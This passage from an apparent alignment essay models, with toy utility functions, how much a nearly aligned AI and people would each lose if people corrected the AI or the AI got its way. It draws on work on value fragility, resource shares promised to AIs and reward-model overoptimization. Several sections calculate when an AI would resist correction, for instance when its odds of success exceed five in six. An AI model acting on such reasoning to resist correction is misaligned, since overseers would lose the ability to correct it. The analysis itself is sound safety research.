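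| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Left to itself, the AI would cause the crash, and people's score would fall from 0.9 to 0. If people corrected it, both trains would go straight and the AI would get 0.9 instead of 1.0, a loss of 0.1, or a sixth of its range from 0.4 to 1.0. People lose nine times as much as the AI in points and six times as much relative to each side's range. They also lose about six times as much in standard deviations if all four settings count equally, so the choice of scale makes little difference here.

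This AI might well accept correction. Suppose a failed attempt to resist would leave it with its least favourite setting, in which only train 1 turns. Resisting would then raise its expected score only if its chance of success were above five in six (about 83%). So an AI that would crash two trains if nobody intervened could still have little reason to resist the people who intervene. It would have more reason to resist if failure would leave it no worse off than correction.

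The AI couldn't lose much more than this from a single error about the crash. It would choose the crash only if it scored the crash above 0.9, and the highest possible score is 1. If V matches U everywhere except at the state people consider worst, the AI can lose at most 1 − U(H) by getting H, which gets smaller as people rate H closer to perfect.

A different error produces the opposite result. Suppose the AI agrees with people that the crash is terrible but scores both trains going straight at 0. Its favourite setting is now the one in which only train 2 turns, at 0.7. People would lose 0.2 out of 0.9 because a train runs late, but the AI would lose everything if people corrected it. An AI with both errors would want the crash and hate the setting people want. The table gives each side's loss as a share of the distance from its own lowest-scoring setting to its favourite:

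| The AI's error | AI's share lost | Human share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the crash at 1 | 17% | 100% |
| Scores both trains going straight at 0 | 100% | 22% |
| Makes both errors | 100% | 100% |

If the AI has only one of these errors, it would lose more from being corrected if the error would merely delay a train than if it would cause a crash. How strongly an AI would resist correction is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it would do.

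Cross and colleagues' spiked function can produce either a one-sided or a mutual loss. In the one-dimensional example, V has a downward spike as well as the upward one, and its other scores are at most 0.99. If the downward spike is well away from H, the AI scores H at 0.99 and loses about 1%, while people lose everything in A. If the downward spike is exactly at H, both sides lose everything. V passes the similarity test in either case.

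But people could easily miss the downward spike. If it is 0.0004 wide and centred on H, a future slightly more than 0.0002 away from H lies outside it, and the AI would score that future at close to 0.99. People would hardly notice such a small shortfall. The AI would lose nearly everything only if people achieved almost exactly the best future by their own values. Similarly, the upward spike would endanger people only if the AI optimized precisely enough to hit it, which Cross and colleagues assume a sufficiently powerful AI would do.

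### Boredom from the AI's side

Yudkowsky explains why people would find one endlessly repeated experience worthless, but he doesn't explain how his imagined mind that never gets bored would feel about a future full of varied experiences.

Suppose a future has room for a million experiences. The AI scores it by adding up the quality of every experience. People also add up quality, but they count repeated experiences only once. The AI would fill the future with copies of the best possible experience, which has a quality of 1. It would score that future at 1,000,000, but people would score it at 1. Suppose people would instead choose a million different experiences with an average quality of 0.8, which both sides would score at 800,000. The AI would then rate the human-aligned future at 80% of its own, while people would rate the AI's future at 1/800,000 of theirs.

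The AI loses so little because its only objection to variety is that most of the experiences are slightly worse than the best one.

An argument in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) helps to locate each side's loss. It compares two worlds with equally many people. In the world called Variety, everyone has a very good life, no two lives are much alike, and the best are only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Forethought finds Variety better, but shows that almost all prominent theories of population ethics imply the reverse. The argument has two steps:

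1. Raise every life in Variety to the level of the best one, without making the lives more alike. This is an improvement, since some people gain and nobody loses.
2. Replace these lives with copies of the best one. Everyone is still at the same level, so a theory that considers only how well off people are will regard the result as equally good.

An AI that adds up the quality of lives would gain only from step 1. If the lives were already almost as good as the best, it would gain very little, and it would lose just as little by getting Variety instead of Homogeneity. Step 2 is a loss for people who value variety but makes no difference to the AI.

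Few people would say that a second copy of a wonderful experience is worth nothing. Forethought proposes a milder view, on which near-duplicates add less and less, and the value of any one type of experience approaches a limit. Each near-duplicate counts almost in full until there are a great many of them. Suppose x units of one type count as x / (1 + x/1000). Ten units then count as about 9.9, a thousand count as 500, and no number counts as more than 1,000. People would now score the AI's future at about 999, at most an eighth of 1% of what they could get from their own. The AI would lose hardly any more than before, because people could still choose a million different experiences with an average quality of 0.8, and they would choose something at least as good.

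The human loss would shrink if people valued variety only as a means to something else. Forethought considers two such explanations. Variety might help people explore and learn, or it might be a sensible precaution when nobody is sure which experiences are best. If these fully explained the preference, people might be content with repetition on reflection, and U would move closer to V. Forethought doubts that they fully explain it. It suggests that most people with an extremely long life ahead would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly reliving the best one, even if they knew they would never get bored.

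The AI's loss depends on how much better the best experience is than the others. Suppose the best experience is a thousand times as good as the average one in the human-aligned future. That future now scores 1,000 on both functions, so the AI rates it at only 0.1% of its own future. People still score the AI's future at 1, which is 0.1% of their best, so each side loses 99.9% of the value if it gets the other's future.

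U and V differ by the same amounts as before. The AI and people give H the same score, but the AI scores A 999,999 points higher, so the two losses add up to 999,999. When the average quality was 0.8, the AI lost 200,000 points and people lost 799,999. Now the AI loses 999,000 and people lose 999. The AI loses a thousand times as many points as people do, even though both lose the same share.

If the average quality is m, the AI keeps a fraction m of its best score in H, and people keep 1 / (1,000,000 × m) of theirs in A. The product of these fractions is always one in a million, so if either side keeps more than 0.1%, the other keeps less. In this model, an AI that would be fairly happy with the human-aligned future would leave people with almost nothing in its own.

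*No Easy Eutopia* gives some reasons to take the thousand-to-one case seriously. Forethought expects the very best uses of resources to produce far more value than almost any others, and notes that some people say they would give up thousands of times as much ordinary happiness for certain experiences. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic seizures could be worth ten years of life, although Forethought doubts he would have made the trade. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

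This is weak evidence about the human-aligned future, because people would look for the million best different experiences to fill it with, rather than typical ones. We need to know how far quality falls between the best experience and the millionth best, and we can't learn that from comparisons within one human life. If slight variations on the best experience counted as different, the average could stay close to 1. But if people discounted near-duplicates, as they would on Forethought's view, they would have to look further from the best, and the AI would lose more.

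### Goods that people need together

Yudkowsky's claim that a single loss can ruin the future depends on how human values combine. Suppose that people need two goods together, such as happiness and freedom, and score a future by the smaller of the two amounts, a and b. The AI instead scores it by the weighted sum 0.49a + 0.51b. One unit of resources can produce a total of one unit of the two goods.

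People would produce half a unit each of goods a and b, which both sides score at 0.5. The AI would produce only b, which it scores at 0.51 and people score at 0. The AI would lose about 2% of its score in the human-aligned future, while people would lose everything in the AI's. The two functions agree exactly whenever the amounts of a and b are equal, so nobody could tell from those cases that only people need both goods.

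If the roles are reversed, so that the AI needs both goods and people add them together, people would produce only b. They would lose 2% if they got the AI's balanced future instead, while the AI would lose everything if it got theirs. When both sides added the goods together with nearly equal weights, each lost only about 4%.

Forethought suggests that the value of the future may be the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. On this model, a world of happy and free clones could be far from ideal. Suppose there are five factors, each between 0 and 1, and that resources allow them to add up to 4. People who multiply the factors would set each of them to 0.8, for a score of about 0.33. Suppose the AI instead takes a weighted average, giving diversity a weight of 0.19 and each of the other four 0.2025. It would raise those four to 1 and let diversity fall to 0, for an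 average of 0.81. People would score this future at 0. The AI would score the human-aligned future at 0.80, so it would lose only about 1.2% by getting that future instead of its own.

Even if the AI's values were as demanding as ours, each side could lose very little in the other's future if both need the same goods. Suppose people score a future at a^0.5 × b^0.5 and the AI scores it at a^0.49 × b^0.51, where a and b are the resources spent on two goods. Both sides' values are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, because a future that lacked either good would be worthless to them. But neither side would leave out a good. People would split their resources equally and the AI would split them 49 to 51, so each would lose only about 0.02% in the other's future.

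### Missing, extra and replaced values

The losses are very different when one side needs something the other doesn't care about. Suppose people need ten goods, each of which takes one unit of resources to produce, and score a future by whichever good it has least of. With one unit of resources, they would produce 0.1 of each. An AI that scores futures the same way but needs only nine of the goods would produce about 0.111 of each and none of the tenth, so people would lose everything in its future. The AI would lose 10% in the human future, getting 0.1 of each good it needs instead of 0.111, because some of the resources would go to the good it doesn't care about.

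If the AI needs all ten goods and also an eleventh that people don't care about, people would produce none of the eleventh and the AI would lose everything. The AI would produce about 0.091 of each good, so people would lose only about 9% in its future. The loss is total for both sides if the AI needs nine of the human goods and has a substitute for the tenth:

| The AI's goods compared with the human ones | AI's share lost | Human share lost |
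|---|---|---|
| One missing | 10% | 100% |
| One extra | 100% | 9% |
| One replaced by another | 100% | 100% |

Yudkowsky's three minds most resemble the AI whose values are missing one good, so they are poor evidence that a nearly aligned AI would find a human-aligned future worthless. His mind without boredom could still lose nearly all the value available to it, but only if repeating the best experience produced far more of what it wants than a varied future would.

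The loss isn't always mutual when the AI has a different value in place of a human one, either. Suppose the AI adds up its ten goods with equal weights, instead of needing all of them. People would still produce 0.1 of each of the nine goods they share with the AI, for a total of 0.9. If the substitute good takes as many resources to produce as each of the others, the AI could get a total of 1 by itself, so it would lose only 10%. It would lose nearly everything only if the same resources could produce far more of the substitute. People would lose everything in both cases, because they need the good that the AI would leave out.

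## What the AI's values demand and what a human-run future would supply

If people kept 99% of the universe's resources and used the other 1% exactly as an AI wished, one AI might count that as a nearly total loss and another as a nearly complete success. This could happen even if both wanted the same things, because the second AI would need far fewer resources to get most of what it values.

### Resource-hungry and easily satisfied values

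An AI's values are resource-hungry if the score it gives a future grows in proportion to the resources that serve those values. A future that devotes 1% of resources to them is then worth 1% as much to the AI as its own future. An AI is easily satisfied if a small amount of resources gets it most of what it wants. For example, if it scores a future at r / (r + 0.0001), where r is the share of all resources that go to its purposes, then a 0.01% share gets it half of the highest possible score, and a 1% share gets it 99%.

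Carlsmith points out that the usual picture of a paperclip maximizer assumes values that take vast resources to satisfy. An AI might value many things, only some of which would take galaxies to achieve. The most demanding of its values will eventually determine how it uses resources, but not necessarily how satisfied it is. Suppose an AI gets 99% of its score from a few flourishing cities and the last 1% from covering as many planets as possible with flowers. Once it had built the cities, it would spend everything else on flowers. It would still rate a human-run future with flourishing cities and no extra flowers at 99%, even though an observer might conclude from its spending that it cared about little besides flowers.

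*No Easy Eutopia*, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organisation Forethought, takes a similar approach to human moral views. It scores extinction at 0 and a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. It calls a moral view "fussy" if few futures would score above 0.5 on it without a serious effort to bring about the best ones, and "easygoing" if many would.

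MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and very happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They give this future illustrative scores of 0.8 on a view that puts a low upper limit on value and 0.0001 on a view without a limit. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources used, even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible.

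An AI could agree with people about how everyone should live and still find their future nearly worthless if people were content with one solar system and the AI wanted that way of life spread throughout the universe. Nobody would notice this difference while people and the AI were working on only one planet.

Diminishing returns don't always make an AI easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI scores the universe at x / (x + 1), where x is the number of galaxies full of what it wants. If nobody else produces any, one galaxy gives it about half as much value as 99 would. But if aliens have already filled a million galaxies, one more adds about a hundredth of what 99 more would. Forethought makes this argument about moral views that limit the value of the whole universe. People contribute such a small part of the total that the limit hardly affects the value of what they add, so these views are resource-hungry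 in practice. An AI is easily satisfied only if it cares about what Earth's civilization adds and stops wanting more at a level that civilization can reach.

How the AI weighs things it dislikes also matters. Suppose a future fills all 10²² stars within reach with things the AI likes, except for one star's worth of something it hates. An AI that subtracts the bad from the good before applying diminishing returns will score this future at almost 1. But suppose an AI applies diminishing returns to each separately, and is half satisfied by one star's worth of good things. If it is just as sensitive to bad things, it will score the good at almost 1 and the bad at −0.5, for a total of about 0.5. Forethought's *Better Futures* calculates that one part in 10²² is enough to stop a future from being mostly great on a moral view of this kind. If the AI's dislike has no limit, slightly more of what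 it hates could make the future worse than an empty universe.

In Forethought's model of value as a product of factors, no future can score below zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response, calls this a major mistake. People might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, for example, or deny moral consideration to digital beings. The objection is also relevant to an AI's rating, because an AI that gave animal suffering more weight than people do might prefer an empty universe to one where people had filled a billion planets with forests and predators.

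Forethought concludes that most plausible moral views are fussy. The main exception subtracts the bad from the good, then puts a low limit on the total. On that view, if a million galaxies of horrors exactly balanced some number of galaxies of good things, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. That implication is a reason to reject the view as a moral theory, but it isn't evidence that an AI won't have such values, since training doesn't select for philosophical plausibility. However, a nearly aligned AI resembles its makers, so if human values turn out to be resource-hungry on reflection, its values probably will too. Carlsmith, by contrast, suggests that people may clash less than the fragility argument predicts because many of their wants can be fully satisfied, and he asks whether developers could give AIs values like that.

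### How specialized the AI's wants are

A human-run future might devote a large share of the universe's resources to things an AI wants and still produce little of them, if people use those resources inefficiently. Suppose a tenth of the resources happen to produce what the AI wants, but only a hundredth as efficiently as the AI could. A resource-hungry AI would rate that future at 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%, of its own. The easily satisfied AI with the score r / (r + 0.0001) would still rate it at 91%, because the large quantity of resources makes up for the poor efficiency.

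| What the human future supplies | Resource-hungry AI | Easily satisfied AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of resources, used exactly as the AI would | 1% | 99% |
| 10% of resources, at a hundredth of the efficiency | 0.1% | 91% |
| One galaxy out of 20 billion, used exactly as the AI would | 0.000000005% | 0.00005% |

The last row shows that "easily satisfied" depends on the amounts involved. This AI needs about two million galaxies to get halfway, so a single galaxy is worth almost nothing to it, whereas an AI that got halfway with one star would be very satisfied with a galaxy.

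Forethought expects resource-hungry values to favor very specific uses of resources. If each region of the universe adds to total value independently of the others, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. In a footnote to the collected series, Forethought adds that the vast majority of possible uses of resources seem to be worth essentially nothing.

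Forethought defines fussy views by how they rate futures that nobody has made a special effort to perfect. But in the human-aligned future, people have optimized as well as they can for values close to the AI's. The AI that gives nature a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.30 can't lose more than about 20% in that future, however resource-hungry it is and even if most arrangements of matter are worthless to it. A fussy AI loses nearly everything only if the arrangement that people find best is poor by the AI's standards.

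That could happen to an AI that seemed close to people in every practical matter. Forethought describes three theories of what makes a life go well: pleasant experience, getting what you want, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present they mostly recommend the same things, such as health, education and money, but they would recommend different things to anyone who could design new kinds of minds. Suppose an AI learned the first theory from today's cases, while people on reflection preferred the third. If machines that did nothing but feel bliss produced far more pleasure per unit of resources than rich human lives, the AI would find a universe of such lives nearly worthless.

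The AI with extra weight on wild nature would also have to settle what counts as nature. So far, "nature" has meant land that people might build on. Forethought notes that some environmentalists would regard the settlement of other stars as a catastrophe and want most of the reachable universe left as a permanent nature reserve, while other people would see a barren planet as a wasted opportunity. If the AI counted lifeless planets as wild nature and people counted only living ecosystems, that difference would matter more than the change of weight from 0.30 to 0.35. People might fill galaxies with cities and forests that the AI saw as damage.

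### Time horizons and rules about conduct

The comparison changes if the AI cares only about the near future. Carlsmith observes that people might eventually push their values to extremes that an AI would hate, but only after the period it cares about. An AI that wants its present users' projects to go well over the next ten years only has to compare those years under human direction with the same years under its own. It might score the first 95 and the second 100, even if the human-run future becomes very strange a million years later.

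An AI that gives later years less weight, but has no cutoff date, can still care a great deal about the far future. Suppose it discounts the future by 5% a year. A year a century from now then counts for about 0.6% as much as this one. But if the resources in use grow a billionfold by then and the AI values outcomes in proportion, that year will matter to it about six million times as much as the present one. The discount removes the AI's interest in the far future only if it reduces the weight of later years faster than the economy grows. Even a cutoff of fifty years might include the period in which people divide up the stars, since Forethought thinks expansion beyond the solar system could begin within years or decades if AI drives explosive industrial growth.

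People might be more impatient than the AI. If they used up resources quickly because they discounted the future, an AI that didn't discount would think they had wasted an enormous amount. It could approve of everything they made and still value their future at a small fraction of its own.

An AI might also follow rules against conduct such as lying or stealing, which concern its own actions and not how the universe turns out. Suppose half of an AI's score depends on whether it has kept its rules and half on the long-run future. If it keeps its rules and accepts a human-run future that supplies only 1% of what it wants in the long run, it scores 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505. If it lies and steals to get everything it wants in the long run, it scores 0.5. It therefore slightly prefers the human-run future, although an AI with the same long-run goals and no rules would consider that future only 1% as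 good as getting everything it wants.

If an honest route existed, the AI's own best future, A, would then be one that it reached honestly. A could score 1, and the human-run future would score only slightly more than half of that. Rules of this kind therefore reduce the AI's loss most when it could not get its own future without breaking them. Carlsmith also doubts that the fragility argument applies neatly to such an AI, because the argument concerns functions that score entire histories of the world, and rules about conduct may not fit that form.

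### How hard people would optimize

If people stopped short of the extremes that the fragility argument assumes, and settled on a future where similar values still agree, the AI might do much better by its own values. How much better would again depend on what those values demand.

Suppose people choose the future that scores highest on their values, U, from a set of ordinary futures on which U and the AI's values, V, differ by at most one point. The AI then loses at most two points compared with its favourite in that set, so if that favourite scores 100 on V, the AI gets at least 98. If its favourite among all possible futures, including exotic ones, scores 105, it gets at least 93% of what it could have had. If a resource-hungry AI's favourite scores a million, that AI gets about 0.01%. Both AIs benefit when people keep to ordinary futures, because an exotic future chosen without regard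 to V might be worth nothing to either, but the resource-hungry AI still loses almost everything it could have had.

Carlsmith leaves open whether people would hold back, but if researchers learn to make powerful systems optimize mildly, as quantilizers do, people with superintelligent help could presumably use the same methods. One reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* recommended something like mild optimization for society as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a near-best future to a small island that an expedition hopes to reach. The reader preferred to think of society as the ship, which people keep improving so that it drifts towards better waters. The reader argued that, by Forethought's own account, the expedition will probably miss the island, and that it might end up somewhere much worse than a society that settled for a very good region. Such a society would also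 be less likely to arrive at a future that only beings with human values would consider good.

There is some reason to think that people will use most of the universe. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers what very rich people would buy once they had satisfied their ordinary wants. They would spend the rest on whatever they could still use more of, which might be altruism but might equally be thousands of blissful copies of themselves, galaxy-scale art, or galaxies to collect for their own sake. Present-day billionaires give away roughly $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, so great wealth doesn't reliably make people generous. Even if only a few people have unlimited wants of this kind, they will have a use for every galaxy.

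This makes it harder to predict what a human-run future would supply. A nearly aligned AI learns about human values mainly from what people want now, when nobody can collect galaxies. It may share most of those wants but none of the wants that would eventually use most of the resources.

### A future shaped by many parties

Carlsmith says that many people worry less about fragile values when power is spread among many groups, even if no group shares their exact values. He looks for a good reason to worry less and doesn't find a strong one. If the groups merge their goals to avoid waste, they may act like a single agent with slightly different values, which is what people were worried about originally. If they divide up the universe and each optimizes its own part, an outsider may find every part worthless.

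He considers several reasons for hope. With more groups, one is more likely to share your values, but if values are fragile it would have to share them exactly. Rivals might stop each other from getting more than about 90% of what they want, and perhaps only the last 10% requires extremes, but he can't think of a convincing example. He also takes seriously the idea that when groups with different values have to live together, they do something healthier than divide the world between them, but he can't say why the result would be better by the standards of someone outside those groups.

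One commenter replied that groups might value each other's independence and want each group to run its part of the future in its own way. Values that include this wish would not be fragile, though the commenter wasn't sure the wish would survive reflection. The wish would help an AI only if the AI shared it, or if people counted the AI among those entitled to a part.

A simpler argument applies to an easily satisfied AI, however. Suppose a hundred groups each control 1% of the universe. None of them has the AI's exact values, but one happens to make what the AI wants at a hundredth of the best possible efficiency, and the other 99 make none of it. Together they supply a ten-thousandth of what the AI could produce if it controlled everything, so the AI with the score r / (r + 0.0001) rates this future at 50%. If any one of the other 99 groups had controlled everything, the AI would have got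 none of what it wants. A resource-hungry AI would rate the divided future at 0.01%, so Carlsmith's doubts still apply to it.

Diversity among the groups in a human-run future helps an AI that needs only a little of what it likes, because a single group can make it. But if the AI can't tolerate even a little of something, diversity hurts, since one group in a hundred may produce it.

### Agreement after reflection

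An AI would lose nothing by being corrected if it and the people correcting it would eventually want the same future. Forethought thinks that even people are unlikely to agree that closely with one another. Much of today's agreement is about things like health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose, and it may not last once everyone has them. People also have reasons to conform to their neighbours, and they have done very little moral reflection so far. More reflection could drive them apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

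Agreeing on a moral theory might not be enough either, since even classical utilitarians would have to settle which experiences are best and what size and type of brain produces them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts beyond what people would endorse, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for everyone to settle these details the same way. If there are such facts, people might find them so alien that they would choose not to learn them, or would learn them but not act on them. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the essay should have given more prominence to its main assumption about what follows if moral realism (the view that such facts exist) is true.

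What this means for an AI depends on who would agree with whom. After reflection, almost nobody might converge, or many people, aliens and AIs might. MacAskill and Moorhouse find each of these more likely than the common view that people would converge with each other but not with AIs. They argue that shared human preferences are too weak to lead everyone to the same tiny target. If people did all reach it, the cause would probably be something about the world, such as much stronger arguments for one view than for the others, and that could persuade an AI too.

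If they are right, wide convergence would make the AI's loss small, provided that both the AI and people acted on what they had learned. Without convergence, each person would have a different human-aligned future, so the AI would have no single one to compare with its own. A nearly aligned AI might find some of these futures excellent and others worthless, as would most people. The argument is weaker for someone whose values are easygoing, since a wide range of outcomes would be good enough and people might reach one of them through shared preferences alone.

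### Trade between value systems

Parties who still disagree can try to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this the most likely way to reach a near-best future. In a summary of the essay, MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who mainly want to protect natural ecosystems and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. The environmentalists could have the Earth and the utilitarians the distant galaxies, and both would get most of what they want. An AI that needed only one solar system to satisfy its values could make the same bargain with people who wanted everything else.

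Trade can also work through what Forethought calls hybrid goods, which satisfy two sets of values with the same resources. If one side cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Suppose each being is 90% as good as the best possible being by each side's standards. Both sides would then get 90% of the value they would get from controlling all the resources, whereas each would get only 50% if they split the resources evenly and used them separately.

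Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a possible bargain in a disagreement similar to the one about wilderness. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, while deep ecologists want to keep ecosystems as they are. The welfarists might offer to remove only 60% of the suffering animals and to preserve some of everything. They would choose the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might value this at about 60% of complete victory, compared with 50% for an even chance of complete victory.

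Two sides have less to gain from bargaining when each always wants more resources. If both want as much as possible of something very particular, a single arrangement is unlikely to be nearly the best for both, and each may do about as well by keeping its own resources as by bargaining. MacAskill expects more groups to be in this position after superintelligence, once they have satisfied all their other wants.

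Similar values can make this worse. Suppose Annie and Bob both want the universe full of worship, but of different gods, and Claudia cares about the environment. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Claudia could probably gain more by trading with Annie or Bob than those two could by trading with each other, because no act of worship would satisfy both of them. A nearly aligned AI that disagreed with people only about which kind of happiness was best might likewise gain little from trading with them. But if it valued the same goods as people and only weighted them slightly differently, each side would already like most of what the other produced, so it would hardly matter that there was little to gain from trade.

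A later Forethought essay, *Moral public goods are a big deal*, makes a more optimistic case. It considers people who care a little about goods that serve everyone's moral values, but care more about their own private wants. Suppose a million people each control one unit of resources. A unit spent privately is worth 1 to its owner, and a unit spent on restoring wild habitats is worth 0.001 to every person. Nobody has a reason to spend a unit on habitats alone, but if everyone does it, each person gets 1,000 instead of 1. If people managed to coordinate, an AI that shared the concern for habitats would raise its rating of the human future from almost nothing to almost the maximum. Forethought tentatively concludes that power should be spread fairly widely, since that leaves more room for such agreements. An outsider who shares people's moral concerns therefore has a better reason to prefer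 many parties than the one Carlsmith found.

Bargaining also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat them unless he pays her. If people carried out such threats, a small part of the universe might contain things that many groups consider terrible, and that could cancel most of the good for anyone who weighs bad things heavily. Nobody would make threats aimed at an AI's old values after its correction, because nobody with those values would be left to pay. But a nearly aligned AI hates most of the things that people hate, so threats against people would also lower its rating of their future.

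A corrected AI also can't take part in the trade. The bargains MacAskill and Moorhouse describe are between groups that control resources and still hold their values when they negotiate. After correction, the AI works for human values, so trade will advance its old values only if some people happen to share them or if the AI made an agreement before it was corrected.

Taking all this together, MacAskill guesses that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is about 5% to 10% of what it could be. In an earlier book he put it below 1%. If he is roughly right, an AI would lose much more than the difference between U and V suggests. Suppose people achieve 10% of the value of H by their own standards, and an uncorrected AI would achieve all of A. The AI with weights of 0.65 and 0.35 would rate the actual human future at no more than about 13% of its own. An AI with exactly human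 values would rate it at 10%, so almost all of the loss would come from people failing to achieve what they themselves value.

A low percentage doesn't mean that either of them would find the future bleak. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warned against reading a tiny fraction of the best possible value as "barren". A future with only that fraction might still be far better than today's world, with real joy, freedom and discovery.

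### Concern for the AI's values and promises of a share

Carlsmith calls concern for what others want "niceness", and thinks it plausible that some people's values already include it, at least towards beings whose welfare matters morally. He expects niceness to raise an AI's rating of a human-run future most when the AI is easily satisfied.

A small calculation shows how much that condition matters. Suppose people's own purposes are resource-hungry, and people give them a weight of 99% and the AI's score a weight of 1%. If the AI's values are resource-hungry too, each unit of resources is worth 99 times as much to people when they use it themselves as when they give it to the AI. They will therefore give the AI nothing, even though they care about it. If the AI's score is instead r / (r + 0.0001), where r is its share of the universe's resources, the first small amounts raise the score so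 quickly that people will give the AI about 0.09% of the universe, which brings its score to about 90% of the maximum.

An AI that wanted a lot of resources could still benefit from people's niceness where they had no strong preference. If people didn't mind which of two kinds of forest grew on a planet, even a slight concern for the AI would lead them to choose the kind it preferred.

People could also promise the AI a share of resources, even if they didn't care about its values. Carlsmith suggests building institutions and commitments that make a human-run future acceptable to AIs, much as people already do to live with one another. He leaves open how to do this and how to weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. A promise of 1% of the universe would raise the AI's rating of the human-run future from 0.1% to about 1.1% if it was resource-hungry, and from 91% to 99% if it was easily satisfied.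 People would have to give the resource-hungry AI about half of the universe to raise its rating to 50%.

The promise has to be credible, which is difficult because the AI will stop wanting what people promised once they correct it, so it couldn't complain if they broke the promise. Forethought expects superintelligence to make "iron-clad contracts" possible, but the AI would need to trust such a contract before its correction. Somebody would also have to manage the share afterwards. If people managed it with only a rough idea of what the AI had wanted, they might use it a hundredth as efficiently as the AI would have. If the rest of the future contained nothing that either AI wanted, the promised 1% would then be worth 50% to the easily satisfied AI and 0.01% to the resource-hungry one.

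## What kinds of error training leaves in an AI's values

How much a nearly aligned AI would lose by being corrected depends on the kind of error training left in its values. If it has the right values but weighs them slightly wrongly, it would lose little. It may also lose little if it lacks one value or has an isolated large error, though either of those errors could make people lose nearly everything. An AI whose goals are unrelated to what people care about would probably lose almost everything unless it was easily satisfied.

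Nobody can yet read an AI's values directly and compare them with human ones, so most of the experimental evidence comes from reward models. These are neural networks trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Developers then train a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model is a value function produced by training, and researchers can see what happens when something optimizes it hard, but it isn't the same as an AI's values.

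### Optimizing a stand-in for human preferences

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the best-known experiments of this kind. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The gold score corresponds to U and the proxy score to V.

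They optimized the proxy with reinforcement learning and, separately, with "best-of-n", which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far optimization had moved a language model from its starting point using the KL divergence, which is zero if the model still gives every answer with its original probability and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-n, it is about 6 when n is 1,000 and about 10 when n is 60,000.

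With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the initial rise and β the later fall. According to the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their results up to n = 60,000.

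Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Enlarging the language model itself from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters didn't make the gold score peak earlier. The formula also suggests that retraining the proxy during optimization can delay the fall. Retraining it k times at equal intervals would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same.

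Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality. On average, 80% of each extra point on the proxy is a real gain in quality, however hard anyone optimizes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy might learn to reward length and keep doing so when answers became far too long. An AI with this error would value something that was merely correlated with what people want during training.

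Gao and colleagues also list some answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Their scores give a rare glimpse of the loss on both sides:

| Answer | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A muddled passage about mussels (n = 1) | −0.52 | −0.19 |
| A sponge (n = 10) | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| A tornado full of sharp debris (n = 100) | −0.34 | 0.90 |
| A pothole (n = 30,000) | 0.55 | 0.95 |

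Without the pothole, the sponge has the highest gold score and the tornado the highest proxy score. Measured from the mussels as a baseline, choosing the tornado loses about 82% of the sponge's gold score, and choosing the sponge loses about 61% of the tornado's proxy score. If the pothole is included, it ranks highest on both, so choosing by either score loses nothing on the other. This is only one question, and the list includes only answers selected by proxy score. The gold model also scores a pothole above a sponge, so it is an imperfect substitute for people too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

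Overoptimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

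### Rare errors of enormous size

The result of optimization depends on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a proxy equal to true quality plus an error. Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a language model close to its original behaviour. The paper finds that whether this penalty can prevent bad outcomes depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as that size increases.

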